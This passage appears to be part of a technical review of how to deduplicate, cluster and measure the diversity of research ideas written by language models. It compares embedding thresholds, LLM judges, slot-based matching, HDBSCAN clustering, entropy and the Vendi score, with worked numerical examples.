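Researchers can train a model on people's judgments of similarity instead of designing a formula. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) did this in *NoveltyBench* for answers to everyday requests, such as telling a riddle or recommending a car. They call two answers functionally equivalent unless someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent by this definition.

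The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers, using 1,000 to train a classifier based on DeBERTa, a language model for analysing text, and 100 to test it. The paper reports an accuracy of 79% in the main text and 71% in the appendix, and doesn't explain the difference. With only 100 test pairs, either figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points. The classifier still did clearly better than standard measures of text overlap.

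The definition would adapt well to research ideas. A pipeline could assess whether someone who had run one experiment would learn much from running the other. This is closer to what a research team needs to know than whether two texts have similar meanings. It would also let the team treat a change of implementation as important in one project and trivial in another.

The NoveltyBench classifier may not work as well on research ideas. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) compared several measures with the majority vote of eleven people, who each labelled 105 pairs of answers as the same or meaningfully different. The rank correlation with that vote was 0.78 for a Google embedding model and 0.60 for the NoveltyBench classifier. Language models that were told which differences mattered did best, at 0.90 or above.

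Embeddings did better here than on the StructSim test, probably because many of the pairs were obviously different and nobody had designed pairs whose wording and meaning conflicted. On open-ended design and problem-solving tasks, the category closest to research ideas, the correlation fell to 0.66 for the embedding and rose to 0.69 for the classifier, but this comparison used only 15 pairs. Jain and colleagues left out mathematical problem-solving because their annotators lacked the necessary skills. Labelling research ideas would raise the same difficulty, since a reader has to understand two methods to tell whether they differ.

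Each new kind of text may need its own labels. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained a separate classifier to recognise equivalent solutions to mathematics problems, because the NoveltyBench classifier didn't cover them. The new classifier reached 89% accuracy on 200 held-out examples. A similar approach might work for research ideas, given enough labelled pairs.

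### Broad differences and shared methods

Embedding similarity seems to agree best with expert judgment when the differences between ideas are broad. In *A Novel Mathematical Framework for Objective Characterization of Ideas* (2024), 30 experienced designers compared product ideas written by a language model. They rated how similar each of 12 reference ideas was to three others, one from the same embedding cluster, one from a neighbouring cluster and one from a distant cluster. For 10 of the 12, their most common ratings followed the expected order of "very similar", "somewhat similar" and "very different".

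In the other two cases, the designers swapped the first two ratings. One of these reference ideas was a dish cleaner that shakes food off with ultrasonic waves. Its cluster also contained a device that sterilises clean dishes with ultraviolet light, but the designers more often judged a sink attachment from the neighbouring cluster to be "very similar". Like the ultrasonic cleaner, the attachment removes food from dishes, but it does so by soaking and spraying them. For all 12 reference ideas, the designers agreed that the idea from the distant cluster was very different.

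The ideas in a pool usually address the same topic, so a deduplication filter has to tell their methods apart. Evidence from published papers suggests that embeddings are weakest at this. *Beyond Single-Score Ranking* (2026) describes CSFCube, a set of computer-science papers that experts graded separately for similarity of background, method and result. A system ranks papers by their similarity to a given paper, and it scores close to 1 if it puts those with the highest expert grades first.

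The citation-trained embedding model SPECTER scores only about 0.37 for similarity of method, far below its score for background. Newer systems have the same weakness, and the best scores in the *UniFAR* (2026) comparison were about 0.73 for background and 0.48 for method. A system can therefore be good at finding papers on the same problem but much worse at finding papers that solve it the same way.

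Larger embedding models may have narrowed the gap. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026) tested Qwen3-Embedding-8B on the same expert grades, alongside a 27-billion-parameter language model that read both texts together. When the query contained only the sentences about the relevant aspect, the language model led by three to five points out of 100 on each of four measures. These scores combine background, method and result, so they don't show whether the embedding compares methods better than earlier ones did. The expert grades measure how related two papers are, and papers can use related methods without being duplicates.

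*IdeaTaste* is closer to the problem of matching research ideas. For each 2026 machine-learning paper, its system used keywords and MiniLM embeddings to find the five most similar machine-written proposals. A language model then judged whether each proposal had substantially the same problem and approach as the paper, and found a match in fewer than one pair in 1,000. Being among a paper's five nearest neighbours is therefore very weak evidence that a proposal contains the same idea.

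The 99.9% figure can't be taken as the share of matches above 0.8 that would be false, because the search always returned five neighbours, however low their similarity, and a proposal is more likely to repeat another from the same model than a later human paper. Three annotators with computer-science training also labelled 40 pairs by hand. Their labels are the closest available to expert judgments of whether two machine-learning ideas are the same, but *IdeaTaste* used them to check the language model and doesn't compare them with cosine similarity.

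### What a false-merge rate would require

None of these results gives a false-merge rate for a threshold of 0.8. The engineers in the StructSim study chose which of two variants was closer to an original, whereas a threshold decides whether a pair is close enough to merge. A filter at 0.8 merges all three ideas if the original's similarities to the variants are 0.86 and 0.83, and none if they are 0.62 and 0.55, whether or not the embedding ranks the variants correctly. An agreement rate of 51% is therefore compatible with many false merges or with none.

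The texts also differed. The variants described product designs in at most 50 words, while Si and colleagues' seed ideas were much longer and shared a template.

Other uses of a 0.8 threshold don't show whether embedding similarity agrees with expert judgment either. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024) treated product ideas as identical if their similarity was above 0.8, using Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. They chose the threshold by testing, but the paper gives no error rate. One of its examples is a pair of clothing-repair kits with a similarity of 0.82. The second kit includes fabric adhesive for students who can't sew, so a reader comparing mechanisms might keep both as separate ideas.

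A threshold of 0.8 was clearly too low in *CREDENCE* (2026), which used a different embedding model, BGE-large, to find repeated factual claims. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 raised the share flagged as redundant by 10 to 11 percentage points, and many of the additional matches were wrong. For example, a statement about when someone was born could count as a duplicate of one about when the same person began to reign. *CREDENCE* used 0.92 instead. That threshold and these errors may not carry over to MiniLM and research ideas.

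Studies of other kinds of text show how to make the missing measurement. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examined 128,408 pairs of programming problems and plotted the share of true duplicates at each level of cosine similarity. The share was below 1% at similarities under about 0.35 and rose almost steadily above that. The same curve for research ideas would show how often a given threshold merges distinct ideas or misses duplicates.

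*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) checked its labels by having two annotators classify the same 250 pairs of news articles, for instance as copies from one source or independent reports of one event. They agreed on 90% of the pairs, and the evaluation used only those. With each method's threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of a comparison set, embedding models caught between 46% and 75% of rewritten articles. A deduplication filter would need a false-match rate much lower than 5%, because it compares each idea in a large pool with thousands of others.

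Measuring this agreement for research ideas should start with a real pool of ideas and a written definition of sameness, such as "same mechanism". Experts would then judge pairs from several ranges of embedding similarity without seeing the scores. Sampling by range ensures enough difficult pairs near the threshold, but the analysis has to weight each range by the number of pairs it contains in the full pool. The table uses invented numbers for a pool of 4,000 ideas.

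| Similarity | Pairs in the pool | Experts call distinct | Estimated false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 6,000 | 30% | 1,800 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 3,000 | 10% | 300 |
| Above 0.90 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |

Here 2,120 of the 10,000 matches, or 21%, are false. The unweighted average of the three percentages is 14%. The false matches are only 0.03% of all eight million pairs, but at that rate the any-earlier rule would still remove more than a third of 4,000 distinct ideas if the matches were independent.

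A second sample should cover deleted ideas, because a false match doesn't always lose an idea. The filter may delete an idea because it resembles a different one, but still keep a true duplicate of it. Experts should compare each deleted idea with the most similar surviving ideas and count it as lost only if none of them is the same idea. They can also find missed duplicates by judging pairs with similarity just below 0.8.

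A sample of 300 deletions would be enough for a useful estimate. If experts found that 10% of them were distinct ideas, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points. If two experts each spent four minutes on every deletion, the review would take 40 hours in total, less than half the average time researchers needed to carry out one idea in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*.

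## Asking a language model whether two ideas are the same

A language model can read two ideas and decide whether they are the same under a written definition, such as "same mechanism". This should help with pairs like ideas 1 and 4 in the image-classifier example, where a few words reverse the mechanism. But a large pool has too many pairs to ask about one by one. StructSim avoids this by having a model describe each idea only once. The methods below instead use embeddings to find pairs that might be duplicates, then ask a language model to decide.

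In a two-stage method, embeddings select candidate pairs and a language model judges whether each pair is a duplicate. The first stage only has to include the real duplicates among the candidates, so the similarity threshold can be much lower than if embeddings were used alone. But the model only compares the selected pairs, so it can't recover duplicates that the first stage missed.

### Checking each proposed merge

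*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that explores a dataset without being given a research question by a person. The system proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it, and uses the results to propose others, up to 500 per dataset. Once the search ends, it removes duplicates in five steps.

1. An embedding model turns each hypothesis into a vector.
2. Hierarchical agglomerative clustering arranges the hypotheses in a tree. It starts with each hypothesis in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two closest clusters. At this point the joins are only proposals.
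3. For each proposed merge, the system takes one representative hypothesis from each cluster. It shows both to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, along with their contexts, variables and relationships.
4. GPT-4o answers several times whether the two are equivalent. If more than 70% of the answers are yes, the system merges the clusters.
5. The system continues up the tree, skipping any merge that involves a cluster whose members it has already judged to be different.

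A tree of *n* hypotheses has *n* − 1 merges, so 500 hypotheses need at most 499 decisions, compared with 124,750 for all pairs.

The prompt counts two hypotheses as the same only if their contexts are identical, their variables refer to the same concepts, and their relationships are equivalent. For example, "among adults, a higher body-mass index predicts lower savings" and "adults with more body mass for their height save less" would be duplicates. The same claim about women only would be a separate hypothesis, because its context differs. Research ideas don't divide as neatly into context, variables and relationship, so a pipeline would need its own fields, such as problem and mechanism.

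The 70% rule makes false merges rarer but misses more duplicates. Suppose the model answers ten times, so a merge needs at least eight yeses. If each answer has a 50% chance of being yes, the rule merges the pair only 5% of the time, compared with 50% for a single answer. If that chance is 90%, the rule merges the pair 93% of the time. Repetition helps only if the answers vary. Agarwal and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 0 for most of the system's agents. If the duplicate check also ran at 0, its repeated answers would nearly always be identical.

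To test the merges, the researchers sampled 120 pairs of hypotheses that the system had placed in the same cluster. One to three of the researchers labelled each pair, and their agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They judged 91% of the pairs to be real duplicates, with a margin of error of about five points. A newer model might do better than GPT-4o. The sample included only pairs from within a cluster, so the test does not measure how many duplicates the system missed.

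The tree can cause missed duplicates. In the image-classifier example, an embedding could easily pair idea 1 with idea 4, which has similar wording, before pairing it with idea 2, its real duplicate. The model would correctly reject that merge, and the system would then skip the next merge, which adds idea 2 to the pair. Ideas 1 and 2 would never be compared, so both would survive. Comparing each idea with several of its nearest neighbours would avoid this.

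### Comparing ideas slot by slot

*IdeaTaste* uses nearest neighbours to compare machine-written proposals with one another and human papers from 2026. A language model first summarises each document in five slots: contribution type, problem, motivation, proposed approach and research plan. It leaves out results and any name the document invents for its own method, so two proposals can't match just because they share a fashionable metaphor. The search for neighbours still uses the original titles and abstracts, so those names can affect which pairs become candidates.

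The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, compares each document's summary with those of its five nearest neighbours. It marks whether each slot matches as if the other slots were hidden, and an empty slot never counts as a match. It also gives the overall verdict on problem and approach mentioned earlier. Sharing a topic, a dataset or a general family of techniques isn't enough for a positive verdict.

Some slots match much more often than others, so the scoring gives more weight to rare matches:

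w = −log₂ p

Here *p* is the share of human papers that match at least one of their five nearest human papers on that slot. The slot's weight is 1 if half of the papers have a match, and 4 if one in sixteen does.

One published example concerns language models that send each word to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Fetching an expert that isn't in fast memory slows the model down. A human-written paper proposes retraining the component that chooses experts so that it favours recently used ones. Proposal A is to predict which experts a prompt will need and fetch them early, without changing the model. Proposal B is to retrain the same component as in the human-written paper, so that the model reuses experts across consecutive words. The table uses the weights for machine-learning systems, the research area of all three.

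| Slot | p | Weight | Proposal A matches | Proposal B matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 28.3% | 1.82 | Yes | Yes |
| Motivation | 42.6% | 1.23 | Yes | Yes |
| Approach | 4.0% | 4.65 | No | Yes |
| Research plan | 7.2% | 3.79 | No | Yes |
| Weighted score | | 11.49 | 27% | 100% |

Proposal A matches two of the four slots but scores 27% (3.05 / 11.49) because those matches are common. The example omits contribution type, which nearly all papers share with a neighbour. The weight of contribution type, calculated from the published scores, is only about 0.07.

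The weighted score is better for measuring variety than for deciding what to delete. Two ideas with the same problem, motivation and plan but different approaches would still score 60%. For deduplication, the overall verdict or the approach slot is more useful.

### How well the slot judge matches people

The three annotators in the *IdeaTaste* study labelled their 40 pairs without seeing the judge's answers. The researchers chose pairs so that the judge had found a match in about half of them on each slot, which means guessing would score about 50%. They also ran the judge five times on every pair.

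| Slot | Agreement among the judge's five runs | Agreement with the annotators' majority |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | 83% | 87.5% |
| Motivation | 77% | 70% |
| Approach | 90% | 87.5% |
| Research plan | 79% | 72.5% |

The result for approach is encouraging because that slot is closest to mechanism, but with 40 pairs its margin of error is about ten points. The result for research plans is more concerning. These pairs came from automated research, where the plan has the largest weight (5.1, compared with 1.4 for motivation), so a wrong answer about the plan changes the score most. On most slots, the judge agreed with the majority at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

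These percentages come from a balanced sample, so they don't give the judge's error rates on an ordinary pool, where nearly all pairs are different. If 1% of 10,000 pairs shared an approach and the judge were right 87.5% of the time on both kinds of pair, it would find 88 real matches and about 1,240 false ones. In practice the judge rarely finds matches, so it must do much better than that on easy pairs, but a balanced sample can't show how much better. The published results also omit agreement on the overall verdict, which a deduplication filter would probably use.

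### How varied the proposals were

*IdeaTaste* measures a population's idea diversity as 1 minus the average weighted share of a proposal's slots that match a close neighbour in the same population. Six language models each wrote populations of 300 proposals under four conditions in four research areas. No model reached the human level of diversity in any area. The table shows results for five of the models in the machine-learning systems area.

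| Source of ideas | Free choice of topic | Assigned topic, with access to earlier proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 34.9% | 71.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 16.9% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.1% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31.9% | 78.0% |
| K2 Horizon | 48.6% | 84.6% |
| Human papers | 85.0% | – |

Assigning topics seems to account for most of the gain. With a topic but no access to earlier proposals, Qwen3.8-27B reached 74.3% and K2 Horizon 82.8%. With assigned topics, four of the six models cited a more diverse literature than the human papers did, but their ideas still overlapped more than those in the human papers.

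The comparison with people probably favours the models, because the human set for this area has 5,188 papers and a larger set gives each paper more chances to have a close neighbour. False matches by the judge, however, would make both the human and the machine-written sets look less diverse than they are, because one match with any neighbour is enough for a slot to count as shared.

### How strict the definition should be

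In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) measured how many bits of hints a language model needs to arrive at the idea of a recent paper, using two definitions of sameness. The looser definition requires the same research direction and type of contribution, and the stricter one also requires the same central object and defining mechanism. With a combination of three models, the median was 43.2 bits under the looser definition and 55.8 under the stricter one. Each extra bit halves the study's lower bound on the chance of reaching the idea without hints, so the stricter definition made that bound about 6,000 times smaller.

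Even the stricter definition ignores some differences that could matter to an experimenter. In one target paper, a system automatically created skills for AI agents from sources such as code repositories and collected them in a shared library. The model proposed a shared library to which agents and users contribute skills. The proposal passed all three rounds of strict judging because it had the same central object and a similar way of organising the skills. Testing it would teach a team little about creating skills automatically.

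### Auditing the pairs that embeddings rule out

Researchers can find out what the embedding stage misses by giving the judge a sample of the pairs that stage discarded. *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on reasoning steps, which are much shorter than research ideas. The system collects 12 answers to a question from four language models and merges steps that make the same claim. To do this, it clusters the steps by embedding similarity, with a threshold of 0.55 for the average similarity between clusters, and a language model then checks each cluster.

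Clustering discarded 83.1% of the pairs, and the judge would have merged only 1.7% of those. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 raised that share to 2.3%, because the looser clusters mixed unrelated steps and the system separated some real matches when it later split them. Lowering the threshold does not always reduce the share of missed matches when the candidates come from clusters.

Parulekar and colleagues interpret the 1.7% as evidence that clustering finds most matches, but whether it does depends on how many of the pairs it kept were matches. The missed matches amount to 1.4% of all pairs (0.831 × 0.017). If half of the kept pairs were matches, clustering found 86% of all matches, but if only a tenth were, it found 54%. An audit should therefore report the number of matches among both the kept and the discarded pairs.

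The judge can also be wrong. If it mistakenly called 1.7% of different pairs the same, it would produce the same result even if clustering had missed nothing, so people should check some of the pairs that the judge would have merged. In *Reasoning Consensus*, 18 graduate students labelled 90 pairs, including 21 below the threshold. They agreed with 83% of the system's merges and 98% of its decisions to keep steps apart.

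In a pool of 4,000 research ideas, checking random pairs would show as little about missed duplicates as about false matches. A better check is to pick 200 ideas at random and have the judge compare each with its 20 nearest neighbours among those the embedding stage left out, which takes 4,000 comparisons. If duplicates are still common around the 20th neighbour, the embedding stage is discarding too much.

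### Cost

The number of calls depends mostly on how a pipeline chooses candidates. These figures are for 4,000 ideas.

| Method | Calls to the judge |
|---|---|
| Every pair | 7,998,000 |
| Merge tree, ten answers per merge | At most 39,990 |
| Five nearest neighbours per idea | At most 20,000 |

At an assumed price of one cent per call, checking every pair would cost about $80,000, while checking each idea against five neighbours would cost $200. The neighbour check would cost less than a tenth of what Si and colleagues paid for one human-run test of an idea.

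Asking about several items at once reduces the number of calls further. Parulekar and colleagues gave the model a whole cluster and asked it to group the steps, which took 16.6 calls per question. Asking about candidate pairs one at a time took 1,247 calls and did not significantly improve the accuracy of the final answers. Using embeddings without a language model lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 67.5%, because embeddings merged distinct steps, such as the same calculation with different numbers. Research ideas are longer than these steps, so fewer would fit in one prompt, and a model might compare them less carefully.

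### Unstable answers and order effects

If a language model changes its answer from run to run, deduplication becomes partly random. Repeating the question and requiring a large majority, as AutoDiscovery does, reduces this randomness but can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

Part of the instability may come from forcing a yes-or-no answer on pairs that are partly alike. *RECITE* (2026) tested GPT-4o as a judge of whether two versions of a clinical trial's entry criteria were equivalent. GPT-4o's agreement with experts, corrected for chance, was 0.69 on a five-point scale but 0.29 for yes or no. The real gap is probably smaller, because the measure for the five-point scale gives partial credit for near misses and the yes-or-no figure was very uncertain. In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues also switched to five options, from "definitely false" to "definitely true",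 when asking a model whether a hypothesis is true. They did so because repeated true-or-false answers exaggerated the model's leaning. A deduplication judge could use a similar scale, and people could review the pairs in the middle.

The order of the two texts can also change the answer. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) had a model pick the better of two research proposals, with each pair shown in both orders. Of the 2,400 judgments, 1,900 (79%) were stable when the order changed. The effect may be smaller for judgments of sameness, because the model doesn't have to choose one text over the other, but results on preferences can't show whether it is.

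*IdeaTaste* shows the two ideas in each pair in random order, which prevents a consistent order bias across the pool, but the order can still cause a wrong answer on a particular pair. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) counts a preference only if the model gives it in both orders. The same rule would suit deduplication, since whether A and B are the same idea doesn't depend on which comes first. Merging two ideas only when the model answers yes in both orders doubles the number of model calls and reduces false merges, but misses more duplicates.

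### Judges that share the generator's habits

If the same model writes and compares the ideas, it may make the same mistake in both roles. For example, a model that presents an old mechanism under a new metaphor might also treat the metaphor as a real difference. AutoDiscovery's main experiments run this risk because GPT-4o both proposed the hypotheses and judged which were duplicates.

Using a different model as the judge is a partial solution. Wen and colleagues chose GPT-5.5 because it hadn't generated any of the ideas, but OpenAI also made two of the models that had, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. *IdeaTaste* used a judge from outside all the model families it tested.

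Comparing several judges can reveal a bias towards one model family. *IdeaScientist* (2026) does this for quality scores. It measures how much higher a judge scores its own family's ideas than the other judges do on average, then subtracts the judge's average difference from the others across all systems. If a judge scores its own family's ideas 0.8 points higher than the others do, but scores all systems 0.5 points higher on average, its excess preference is 0.3 points. A pipeline could apply the same calculation to the share of pairs that each judge labels as duplicates.

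Agreement between models is weaker evidence that their answers are right than agreement with human labels. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) asked three models whether each idea contained a method absent from the five papers that inspired it. All three agreed on 77.6% of the labels, which the paper treats as a sign of reliability. But if each model answered yes 90% of the time regardless of the idea, all three would still agree on 73%. Models trained on similar text can also make the same mistake, which only a comparison with human labels would reveal.

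## Clustering ideas and counting the distinct ones

Unlike deduplication, clustering keeps every idea. Suppose a pool holds 200 ideas for coping with wrong labels in training images, and no two are duplicates. Of these, 150 are about filtering the images, 40 about changing how the classifier learns from its errors, and 10 about paying people for new labels. Deduplication would leave this pool unchanged, but clustering would show that three quarters of the ideas take the same approach. A team with money for 12 experiments could then test four ideas from each group, whereas a random choice would include about nine from the largest. Mistakes are also less harmful than in deduplication, because an idea put in the wrong cluster is still in the pool.

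A crowded cluster may still contain the best ideas. Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, analysed 1,368 product and business ideas written by students. Ideas that resembled many others tended to be more valuable than ideas that resembled few. Research ideas may differ, but the finding is a reason to sample from every cluster instead of avoiding the large ones.

### Clusters of embeddings

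The most direct method is to embed every idea and run a clustering algorithm on the embeddings. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with descriptions of 1,891 machine-learning conference papers to find research strategies that recur across the field. It first reduced each embedding from 3,072 numbers to 10 with UMAP, a method designed to shorten vectors while keeping neighbours together. A second algorithm, HDBSCAN, then grouped each dense region into a cluster.

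The number of clusters depended heavily on HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size. A minimum of 10 papers gave 31 clusters, a minimum of 20 gave 16, and a minimum of 40 gave 6. A cluster count is therefore a poor measure of how many distinct ideas a pool contains, unless the pools being compared are clustered with the same settings.

HDBSCAN also leaves out any item that isn't in a dense region. With the setting Zhao and colleagues chose, it left out 47.7% of the papers, and no other setting brought this below 39%. They argue that these papers lie between clusters, often because the papers combine several strategies. They also argue that the ideas in these papers are no weaker than the rest. A pipeline that picked experiments only from clusters would ignore nearly half of such a pool, including many of its most unusual ideas.

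### Grouping by topic or by strategy

Embeddings of ordinary paper descriptions tend to group papers by subject. Two papers about image generation may end up together even if one proves a theorem and the other builds a dataset. To avoid this, Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each description without its subject matter before embedding it. One paper took a technique for judging generated images at several scales and applied it to speech. Its rewritten description begins "Transfer a multi-scale discrimination strategy from one data modality to another".

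They tested this step with an ablation, which reruns a pipeline with one part changed or removed. A second ablation replaced OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large with SPECTER2, the citation-trained model. The table gives each run's silhouette score, which compares an item's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. The score approaches 1 when clusters are compact and far apart.

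| Embedding model | Text | Minimum size | Clusters | Left out | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rewritten | 10 | 31 | 47.7% | 0.584 |
| OpenAI | Rewritten | 15 | 19 | 39.7% | 0.527 |
| OpenAI | Original | 10 | 35 | 35.7% | 0.586 |
| OpenAI | Original | 15 | 2 | 0% | 0.884 |
| SPECTER2 | Rewritten | 10 | 23 | 50.6% | 0.438 |
| SPECTER2 | Rewritten | 25 | 7 | 41.0% | 0.333 |

The least useful result had the best silhouette score. With the original text and a minimum cluster size of 15, nearly everything fell into two huge clusters, one about engineering choices and one about formal theory. These clusters were far apart, but a reader could learn almost nothing from them about what each paper did. With the rewritten text, the number of clusters fell gradually as the minimum size rose.

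The case against SPECTER2 is less convincing because it relies mainly on the silhouette score, which the other ablation showed to be unreliable. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is plausible, though. Papers usually cite others on the same subject, so a model trained on citations should learn subject more than strategy. Asking researchers whether papers in the same cluster share a strategy would be a stronger test.

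Rewriting can also remove details that distinguish one idea from another. For example, "Use disagreement between models to choose training data" describes both a proposal to drop the images on which two classifiers disagree and a proposal to keep only those images. Putting both proposals in one cluster is reasonable because a reader can still see each of them, but deduplicating on the rewritten text could wrongly merge them.

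### Categories from a fixed list

A language model can instead assign each idea to a category from a list written in advance, such as a list of method families. Every idea gets a category, and two pools sorted with the same list are easy to compare, whereas clustering each pool separately would produce different groups.

Zhao and colleagues made their list by having Claude Opus 4.7 combine their 31 clusters into 15 broader patterns, such as "Audit and Pivot an Assumption", in a single call. They expect that repeating the call would give between 12 and 18 patterns. They then labelled each paper with every pattern it used. Papers most commonly had two patterns, and a third had three or more. A system that allows only one label per idea would hide these combinations.

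Fixed lists work worst when an idea fits none of their categories. To look for such gaps, Zhao and colleagues clustered 711 rejected papers separately, which gave 13 clusters, and matched each cluster to the most similar of the 15 patterns. The similarities ranged from 0.897 to 0.986, and they concluded that the rejected papers needed no new category. The list was likely to pass this test because the same rejected papers had helped to form the original clusters. The test also compared averages of many embeddings, and such averages tend to be similar even when the underlying items differ. A more direct check is to include an "other" category and have people read what the model puts there.

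### Clusters of smaller parts

Both methods treat an idea as a single item. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) splits ideas into parts and clusters the parts. A language model summarised the methods of 16,068 papers about language models and extracted "conceptual units", short statements of one technique and its purpose. HDBSCAN grouped units that expressed the same technique in different words, which produced 273 "idea atoms". Each paper became a combination of atoms, so two papers could share one atom and differ in the rest.

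A language-model judge checked the clusters with two tests. In the first, it received four units from one cluster and one from a nearby cluster, and had to find the odd one out. It succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In the second, it had to sort eight units from two neighbouring clusters back into their groups. Its agreement with the original clusters was 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

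These scores are for the clusters before a later step made them looser. HDBSCAN had left 62.8% of the units unclustered, so the average paper had only 1.65 atoms. Artiles and colleagues then added leftover units to their nearest clusters until 80% of all units were in a cluster. This raised the average to 3.38 atoms per paper but mixed more unrelated units into each cluster.

Two ideas can share all their atoms without being duplicates. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote up the same three atoms five times, the texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, but some pairs fell to about 0.76. Artiles and colleagues describe some of these as meaningfully different research ideas. Atoms are therefore better for showing which techniques a pool overuses than for deciding which ideas to delete.

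### Entropy

Once ideas have categories, Shannon entropy measures how evenly they are spread:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here *p* is the share of ideas in a category, and the sum covers all categories. Suppose nine research agents each choose a method, and seven choose one method family while two choose another. The entropy is

−(7/9) log₂ (7/9) − (2/9) log₂ (2/9) = 0.28 + 0.48 = 0.76 bits

If all nine choose different families, the entropy is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. If all nine choose the same one, it is 0.

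Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of categories, which is easier to interpret. Nine agents in nine families give 9, while the split of seven and two gives 1.7 rather than 2 because the second family is small.

Entropy depends on how finely the list divides the methods. Splitting the family of seven into families of four and three would double the entropy from 0.76 to 1.53 bits without changing the ideas. Researchers who use entropy to compare groups of agents, as in the alignment experiments discussed later, therefore need to settle the list before they see the results.

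### The Vendi score

The Vendi score uses the similarity of every pair of ideas to calculate an effective number of distinct ideas, without needing categories. For *n* ideas, the calculation has three steps.

1. Put the similarities in an *n* × *n* table, with 1s on the diagonal because each idea is identical to itself.
2. Divide every entry by *n* and find the table's eigenvalues, λ. These are *n* numbers that sum to 1 and show how the variety divides among independent directions.
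3. Compute exp(−Σ λ ln λ).

For two ideas with a cosine similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9 and (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1. The score is

exp(−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1) = exp(0.325) = 1.38

The Vendi score is 2 for two unrelated ideas, 1 for two identical ones, and somewhere in between for two that are partly similar. A deduplication filter has to count each pair as either one idea or two. The score also agrees with entropy in simple cases. If the nine agents' ideas were identical within each family and unrelated across families, the split of seven and two would again give 1.7.

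Artiles and colleagues used the Vendi score to compare sets of 300 ideas, each made of three atoms from their list of 273. They defined the similarity of two ideas as the number of atoms they share divided by the number of distinct atoms across both. Similarity is therefore 1/5 for ideas that share one atom and 2/4 for ideas that share two.

| How the 300 ideas were chosen | Different combinations | Vendi score |
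|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one idea per call | 190 | 56.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, all in one call | 277 | 197.9 |
| The sampler of Artiles and colleagues | 300 | 225.2 |
| At random | 300 | 250.4 |

In the first row, Claude chose one combination at a time and produced 190 different ones, but so many shared one or two atoms that they amounted to only 56.5 distinct ideas. A count of exact repeats would miss this overlap. The random combinations in the last row had the most variety, but nothing ensured that their parts made sense together, so a high score doesn't imply good ideas. The sampler in the third row looks for atoms that plausibly belong in one paper but that existing authors are unlikely to combine.

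Vendi scores are comparable only when they use the same similarity measure and, ideally, the same number of ideas. If every pair in a set of 300 had a similarity of 0.2, the score would be about 156. If a different embedding model gave every pair a similarity of 0.5, the same ideas would score about 34.

### Mean pairwise distance

Kumar and colleagues measured distinctness by mean pairwise distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, averaged over all pairs of ideas. It is simpler to calculate than the Vendi score, but it can't distinguish a pool full of duplicates from one whose ideas are all moderately similar.

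| Pool | Similarities | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated ideas, each written twice | 1 for two pairs, 0 for four pairs | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| Four different ideas on one topic | 0.33 for all six pairs | 0.67 | 3.5 |

A team could usefully run four experiments from the second pool but only two from the first. The two pools have the same average distance because the large distances between unrelated ideas in the first pool offset the zero distances between copies.

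### Why comparing averages misleads

Some studies compare two sets of texts by averaging the embeddings in each set and taking the cosine similarity of the two averages, or centroids. *AGENTIDEABENCH* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is a poor measure of how much the sets overlap. It compares two reading lists for the same narrow research field, one chosen by the benchmark's designers and the other found by a language model with a search tool.

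On average, only 3.2% of all the papers on the two lists appeared on both, yet the lists' centroids had an average similarity of 0.868. For comparison, Mo and colleagues randomly split the papers on a single topic into halves, which had a similarity of 0.884. They also replaced the papers in a list, a fifth at a time, with others on the same topic. The similarity was still 0.933 with 60% replaced and 0.884 with all of them replaced.

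Averaging causes this because it preserves what the texts share and cancels out much of what makes each one different. In the simplified model from earlier, averaging *m* texts leaves the shared part at length *s* but shrinks the specific part from *d* to *d*/√*m*, so two such averages have the similarity

cos = s² / (s² + d²/m)

If the two parts are equally long, the similarity rises from 0.5 for two single texts to 0.91 for the centroids of two non-overlapping sets of ten texts.

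Centroids can still show whether two sets cover the same topic, since lists from different topics scored only 0.206 in the same study. But they are a poor measure of variety within a topic, which is what a pipeline needs to measure in an idea pool.

The Vendi score did differ between the reading lists, at 4.08 for the designers' papers and 8.31 for the model's. Part of this gap may come from the length of the lists, since the model could run several searches that each returned up to ten papers. The combined list scored 9.45, only slightly more than the model's list alone. Although the designers' papers were different from the model's, they seem to have added little new subject matter.

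More varied reading led to only slightly more varied ideas. Mo and colleagues had each model write three ideas per field, so the highest possible Vendi score was 3. The average score rose from 1.94 with the designers' list to 2.09 when the models ran their own searches, and mean pairwise distance rose from 0.34 to 0.39.

### Estimating how many ideas a generator can produce

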